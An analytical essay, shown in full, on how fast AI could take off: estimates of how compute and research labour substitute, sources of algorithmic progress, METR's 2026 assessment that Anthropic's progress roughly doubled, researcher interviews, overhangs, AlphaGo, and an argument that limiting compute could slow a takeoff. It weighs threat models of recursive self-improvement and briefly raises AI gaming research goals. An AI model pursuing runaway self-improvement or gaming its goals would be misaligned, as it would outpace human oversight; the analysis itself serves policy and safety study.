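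This method gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and holding compute fixed would not prevent an explosion.

But an hour of chip time may be the wrong unit, because the experiments that tell a company how to improve its best models may have to grow as the models do. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research compute by its training compute to estimate how many experiments it could do near the size of its largest training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions. More efficient software doesn't increase the number of these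 large experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for training runs equally.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One version uses the cost of compute per operation, which was falling, so the companies were probably using compute to replace something else. The other uses the cost of compute per frontier experiment, which was rising because training runs were growing so fast. On that measure, the companies were spending a larger share on compute even as it got more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

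The data don't yet show which of the two versions is right. The baseline version uses better numbers, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changes σ, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure.

The alternative version depends on a ratio that Whitfill and Wu largely had to guess. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true one stayed constant, but if the true one changed a lot over time, the result could be badly wrong. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions may explain some of this nearly thirtyfold gap.

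A more general problem is that the data cover only four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to infer many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that the ideal test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper test would vary AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, σ is low.

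### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson expects compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in manufacturing. AI researchers can test an idea on a much smaller model, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They can also choose their experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

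One objection is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and more efficient software doesn't make more of them possible. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

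Davidson also thinks the economic estimates of σ, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87, are a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising can take human organisations years or decades, but fast-thinking AI might do it in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

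Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. If AI increased labour a thousandfold, the formula implies that software progress would be about 10 times as fast at the bottom of this range and 32 times as fast at the top. With a 100,000-fold increase, it would be about 20 and 320 times as fast. A thousandfold increase is near the low end of what Chan and colleagues think one developer's existing chips could supply, so software progress could speed up a lot before the bottleneck limits it. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that better software could have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, with no new hardware.

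There is now some direct evidence that better judgement can save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts research problems such as selecting training data, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for all of them, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the compute. Among leading models, this factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

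Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised the total cost by 53%. However, the 95% interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. A model that could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't need to run it, and models are getting better at predicting results. They have closed about half the gap between the error of a very simple guess and the minimum error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030.

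These results support Davidson's argument about choosing experiments well, but they are much weaker evidence on whether small experiments are enough. Every task fitted on a single chip, and scoring usually took under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the eight tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months, a much slower improvement than in their efficiency. None of the 540 submissions they checked for originality contained a component new to the research literature. Models may be getting better at reaching a known standard efficiently without getting equally good at going beyond it.

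### Progress that appears only at large scale

Davidson's argument based on the past ten years assumes that software improved because researchers kept having good ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain to particular innovations by removing them from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the innovations they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with the LSTM, an older network design. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test still left the total gain under 100 times.

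Most of the missing gain may come from the way the transformer's advantage grows with compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Part of the original 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

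If this is right, measured efficiency can rise for years without anyone discovering anything. Suppose a company trains ever larger transformers without changing the design. Its software appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because each larger run widens the gap, but not at all when compared with another transformer. This would explain why progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. Once software quality exceeds training compute, improving it further doesn't raise capability until training runs grow.

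Scale also affects which discoveries researchers can make. An innovation that would bring large gains in a big training run may look modest in a small test, and a company short of compute could easily discard it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Both are problems for Davidson's hope of learning from smaller experiments.

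However, the evidence for this explanation comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop below 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning could improve the LSTM's results, which would shrink the gap. They didn't test improvements in data, and their study ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

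Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured progress. Companies now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. AI improved considerably in the year before the essay even though training compute grew little, which fits Ho's view and is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale. Better data might keep the loop going without larger training runs, but its benefits could also depend on scale.

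Ho's best guess is that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, compared with the threefold figure behind many estimates of r. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, using the higher figure alone would roughly double it. But if much of the growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, existing estimates of r are too high. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he previously thought, though still possible, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson's range for a nearly identical outcome is 10–40%, so the two disagree less about the probability than one might expect from their arguments.

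### Training time and data

Some delays would remain even with more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that it takes a longer period to let them learn from one round before planning the next. Long training runs also delay the next step, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the result. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such delays would limit progress.

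Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes some ways around this. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse, but a model can use extra compute to improve its answers, and its successor can learn from those. Models can also collect experience in simulations. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect a shortage of data to slow progress but not necessarily stop it. But these methods all use compute, so relying on them would make a shortage of chips more serious.

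### How far control of compute is control of takeoff speed

If experiments have to grow in scale along with frontier training runs, controlling compute gives substantial control over the speed of takeoff. A company with a fixed stock of chips could automate all its research and still see each doubling of efficiency take longer than the last.

Compute would matter even if labour could fully replace experiments, because the AIs doing the research run on chips. In the growth model, the pace of progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is compute. Halving a company's compute in the six-month example makes every doubling take about 1.5 times as long, so ten doublings take 53 months instead of 35. But each doubling would still be shorter than the one before, and one doubling of efficiency would bring the AI workforce back to its original size. Controlling compute would therefore delay a fast takeoff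 in this case, but wouldn't prevent one.

Davidson's range for σ lies between these cases. If σ is below 1, fixed compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but possibly only after software had improved for a period at ten or more times its current rate. That could still be a fast takeoff from a government's point of view.

Forecasts of the effect of slower compute growth depend on the same dispute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete. But its main model assumes that research needs only compute. When human researchers are added as a second input, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead. Neither figure covers the case where AI labour could multiply itself and replace experiments.

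It also matters which compute a government controls. If progress depends on large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, limiting the size of those runs would slow it directly. But if the bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, the same limit could speed progress up. If frontier models were smaller, each experiment would need less compute, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. Limiting a company's total compute would avoid this, as long as the company didn't move chips from training to experiments.

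## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

No company has fully automated its AI research, but several have automated enough of it that a change in the pace of progress might already be visible. METR looked for such a change using unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

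### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR didn't try itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

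Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is a large change, but well short of the tenfold speed-up that worries Chan and colleagues.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

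Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence, and its team wasn't unanimous. METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

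Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model in spring 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer, unreleased models also lie on the steeper line, and adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That favours a lasting change of pace over a single jump, but doesn't establish that the pace is still increasing.

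METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Applying the same share to the 1.4 figure for all developers gives about 1.3 times.

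So far, AI has sped up AI research mostly by helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

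Anthropic reports that its contributors added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The figure was 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Thomas Kwa, in a July note that METR (2026) published, worked out what this implies for research. Researchers also have to think, interpret results and talk to each other, and AI may not speed up any of that. Kwa starts with a simple model:

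research output = (code output)^β × (other output)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI, which Kwa assumes was half. If code output rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output per person rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The table shows results from a more general version of the model, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

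| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When σ is low, researchers shift their time to the work AI hasn't sped up, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would also leave them far more time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled.

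All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and 2.1 times as much research output per person. Much of the new code may also be barely useful, since people now build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times, which in the simple model would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive.

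Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times, counting only help with coding. Overall progress would speed up by less than that, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

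Employees' estimates of their own speedup are weaker evidence. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that more recent models do speed developers up, but people may still misjudge by how much.

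AI can also make people faster without adding much value, because some of the speed-up may be on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a May 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI was then making Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast, and about 1.75 times as fast for research engineering.

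In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the speed of overall progress to how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from growing training compute, so for overall progress to double, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work faster by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times.

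This is close to the 12 times that employees reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's result depends heavily on the overall speed-up. If software and training compute each contribute half of normal progress, researchers need to be only about 2.6 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. For progress to be 3 times as fast, they need to be 25 times as fast. METR considers both rates of progress plausible, and the lower one fits well with Kwa's estimate from the previous quarter.

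### Time horizons and the companies' own measurements

The effect is less obvious outside Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of time horizons. It finds that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli's doubling time for 2023 to 2025 was 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the new rate is about a fifth faster. Even that difference may not be real, because METR changed its tasks.

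The update also included tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI tests for METR. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, the models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If choosing what to work on depends on similar judgement, it could become the bottleneck in research.

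Google DeepMind's figures differ from Anthropic's. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment.

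In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His remark and the October figures could both be accurate. AI can do a lot of the work on its successor without speeding up progress if the work is also getting harder, and the recent gains may have come after the period the figures cover. But without a new measurement, the remark is weaker evidence than the index.

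Anthropic's public statements changed over the same few months. In April 2026 it said that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling of its overall progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic still publicly put the speed-up below two, but wrote in a private version of the same document that it was plausible the figure was already higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

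Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the announcement is mainly a forecast by the company with the best view of the evidence. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

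### What researchers expected

Many people in the field expected some of this. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar progression from AI that helps with programming, to AI that handles parts of a research project, to AI that carries out the whole project.

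They disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies. This could be because company researchers know more about the systems, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join those companies, and the interviews can't show which.

The interviews can't establish what AI researchers in general believe, either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

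Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, which matters for anyone trying to track a takeoff. Only a fifth expected public release. The main reasons given for keeping the models internal were that releasing them would help competitors, and that serving them to customers would use compute that companies could spend on research. Others thought companies need the revenue too much to hold models back. A year later, Anthropic's unreleased models were already enough to change the apparent trend.

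### Whether the loop is strong enough

In September 2026, Naam argued that AI was helping to improve itself, but that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a stronger loop, with already more than half the strength needed.

Naam argues that AI progress has diminishing returns at several stages. Companies have had to increase their resources exponentially to keep a steady pace. Real research is harder than the tests given to models, so impressive scores lead to smaller practical gains. As ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

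Naam also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, though some of that evidence comes from unreleased models that Naam couldn't have known about. Naam's point that ideas get harder to find still holds, and Cotra makes the same point but draws far more alarming conclusions. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to keep helping more to keep progress at twice the old pace. If models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would gradually slow again.

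The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers several sceptics, though it doesn't name Naam. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many goals a computer can check, so AI could become very good at it while remaining poor at most jobs. AI researchers could then fit as much progress as between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and the resulting systems would be much more capable in general.

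One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is defining a goal that AI can't game. Patel gives candidates such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A real improvement in learning should show up on many of these at once. Engineers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images. Patel's answer is reasonable for goals that people have already defined, but METR found that none of the AI-designed tests was useful, which supports Wu on the difficulty of inventing new goals.

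Wu also objected that progress depends on data, which AI can't simply automate. Patel cites a study done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, and machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in what the text is about. If that is right, automated researchers could do this work too. But initial training uses mostly text, so the finding may not carry over to jobs with hardly any examples, which was Reed's concern.

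Patel replies with reasons to think that AI could do most AI research, but doesn't answer Naam's question of whether AI's help would grow faster than the difficulty of the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra calculates that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

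The measurements so far are consistent with both that future and a much slower one. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace, ten years of progress will take five years. If the pace doubles again each year, to four and then eight times the old one, the same progress will take two and a half years, and the next ten years' worth will take less than one. Both cases begin with a year at about twice the old pace, which is all that METR has observed. A fast takeoff requires the pace to keep rising, which is still a forecast.

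## Sudden jumps from parts already available, and the case for fewer parts

A fast takeoff could also happen without AI that improves itself. Suppose developers already have plenty of chips, data, techniques and trained models, but lack one idea that would make AI far more capable. Whoever finds that idea can immediately combine it with resources that took years to accumulate, so AI becomes far more capable within months or weeks.

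*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives two reasons why the last idea might bring a large jump. First, there may be few ideas left to find, so each is a large part of the whole. The paper provisionally defines "few" as at most two new paradigms on the scale of deep learning, plus at most nine smaller breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Second, the last idea may be like a missing gear in an otherwise complete machine. For example, a software copy of a human brain that was 99% finished would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

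### Kinds of overhang

An overhang is a stock of a building block that nobody uses yet but somebody could suddenly start using. The best-known kind is a hardware overhang, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) calls a "computing overhang". If chips keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI proves extremely hard to write, cheap computing power will be abundant by the time the software is written. Its owners could then copy the AI from machine to machine until AIs outnumbered people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) adds that the chips may already be in use for something else, as long as their owners can switch them to AI.

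Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes a subtler version based on speed. Processors at the time ran about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second at most. Software that used the processors well might therefore think much faster than a person, even on a computer with less total computing power than a brain.

An algorithmic overhang consists of techniques that researchers know but haven't yet combined or fully exploited. A data overhang consists of information that people have collected but use badly, as Yudkowsky suspected they do with much experimental data. Trained models can form an overhang too. Today's language models can answer questions on far more subjects than any person and process text far faster. If all they lacked was, say, the ability to keep learning on the job, the first model to gain it would have that breadth and speed from the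 start.

An overhang makes a sudden improvement larger, but it doesn't explain why the improvement would be sudden. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have one that is slightly worse, so not much changes. Copying an AI onto existing chips would have a dramatic effect only if it were far better than whatever those chips ran before. Likewise, if someone builds an AI that exploits a hardware overhang, someone else should have exploited it a little earlier with a slightly worse one. This argument is strong if ability rises smoothly as software improves, but it fails if the AI doesn't work at all without the missing idea.

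### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a real example of known components producing a jump. In the 1990s the strongest Go programs relied on knowledge that people wrote in by hand. According to *The Curve of Capability*, an essay that predates AlphaGo, some of them played no better on a faster computer. In the late 2000s programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games that follow from it. After that, each doubling of computing power raised a program's rating by roughly the same amount.

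The AI company DeepMind combined this kind of search with neural networks that learned to predict strong players' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. By the end of 2014 researchers had published versions of all these techniques, and graphics chips and records of expert games were easy to get. In January 2016 DeepMind reported in the journal *Nature* that the resulting program, AlphaGo, had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the best of those programs, when Crazy Stone had a four-stone head start, which normally makes up for a gap of about four amateur ranks. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

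The version that beat the other programs ran on a single machine, so a giant computer wasn't the main reason for its success. DeepMind's team had published a move-predicting network more than a year earlier, and progress inside the company may have been fairly steady, though the jump looked sudden to outsiders. Outsiders can be surprised even by steady progress, because a company can keep a series of small improvements to itself until the total is very large.

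AlphaGo is weaker evidence about general intelligence because few people worked on computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it, and one would expect a neglected field to have easy improvements left. AI Impacts raises the same doubt about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned several games without human examples. It may have been far ahead of earlier systems partly because hardly anybody had tried to build one program for all those games. By contrast, AI companies now spend enormous sums searching for better general methods.

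### A new learning method

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a much larger jump. He expects somebody to reach superintelligence by discovering a learning algorithm closer to the one in the human brain. He doesn't expect language models to get there at any size. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain, whose design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

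Byrnes thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which estimates millions of person-years. He expects the step to take two years at most, and it might happen within a single training run. Shortly beforehand, most people would still regard the method as an academic curiosity.

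The gap would be so short because most of the work would come earlier. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, and nobody would pay it much attention until it could do something that language models can't. By then it would be close to human level. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player and little more to get it far beyond that, and Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like algorithm.

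None of this requires recursive self-improvement. The new AI would also be excellent at AI research, which could shorten the takeoff further, but Byrnes thinks the decisive step would already have happened.

He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and could train it from scratch, though researchers would more likely use about ten H100 chips. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. Existing chips could then run hundreds of millions of copies, an enormous hardware overhang.

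Byrnes's figure is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen, and a rough comparison with the brain suggests a much higher number. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take the memory of about 1,250 H100s. The figure can be right only if the brain's abilities need far less storage than that.

Critics also expect the first version of any new method to be poor and later versions to improve gradually. Reasoning models, for example, which work through a problem at length before answering, were among the largest advances of recent years, and OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released one. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove. That bottleneck would have to let early versions do impressive things but keep them from becoming superintelligent,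 and he can't think of one that would. But engineers often discover a bottleneck only when they run into it.

Byrnes explained how so many well-funded researchers could have missed a simple idea by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. He noted that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools like search engines, but that now looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues list results that AI has already produced, including faster methods of matrix multiplication and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. If a much better learning method exists, language models may well help to find it, perhaps sooner than the 5 to 25 years Byrnes expected.

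### How often technology jumps

Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, tried to measure how rare they are. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year, a rise of 200 units in five years would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

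| Measure | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per weight of explosive | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 years |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic, 1987 | 140 years |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 years |
| Rating of the best chess program | None, 1984–2018 | under 10 years |
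| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | under 10 years |

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 clearly broke from a well-established trend at least once with a jump equal to over a century of progress at the previous rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps. Only about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These figures are more like an upper limit, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends contained none, although the image recognition trend covers only three years of a competition.

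A fast takeoff requires only years of progress in months, however, not a century. A jump of five years could be enough, and AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten. Ten years is also a lot of progress in AI, a 59,000-fold gain if techniques make training three times as efficient every year. Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. At the same rate, that saving alone equals a little over six years of progress, so it wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' list, although his AI would also be far more capable than those models.

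A technology's usefulness may rise more smoothly than its technical performance. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive energy per unit of weight, but not clearly per dollar. AI Impacts suggests this is because, when crossing a threshold would be very valuable, developers will spend almost as much as it is worth to cross it, so the result is better but also much more expensive. The expense makes a jump in economic output less likely, but it matters less for safety, since the first atomic bombs changed warfare despite their cost.

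The history of AI is ambiguous about whether progress comes in sudden jumps. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues credit mainly the transformer. But its advantage grew with scale, so the gain arrived gradually over the six or so years developers took to build up to the training runs of 2023. If somebody discovered an equally good idea today, when huge data centres are already running, the full gain could arrive with the first big training run.

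Past progress may look smooth partly because the ideas came before the chips needed to use them. Judging by the record of other technologies, a large jump is still unlikely in any given year, but that record is a weaker guide when the other parts are unusually plentiful.

### The argument for fewer building blocks

If a jump draws on accumulated resources, reducing those resources might make it smaller or prevent it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

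1. A takeoff draws on the chips, techniques, trained models and data that are available when it begins.
2. The more of these there are, the faster AI improves once a takeoff has begun, and the more people are able to start one.
3. Governments or companies can limit the supply.
4. Therefore, limiting the supply makes a fast takeoff less likely, or makes the takeoff slower.

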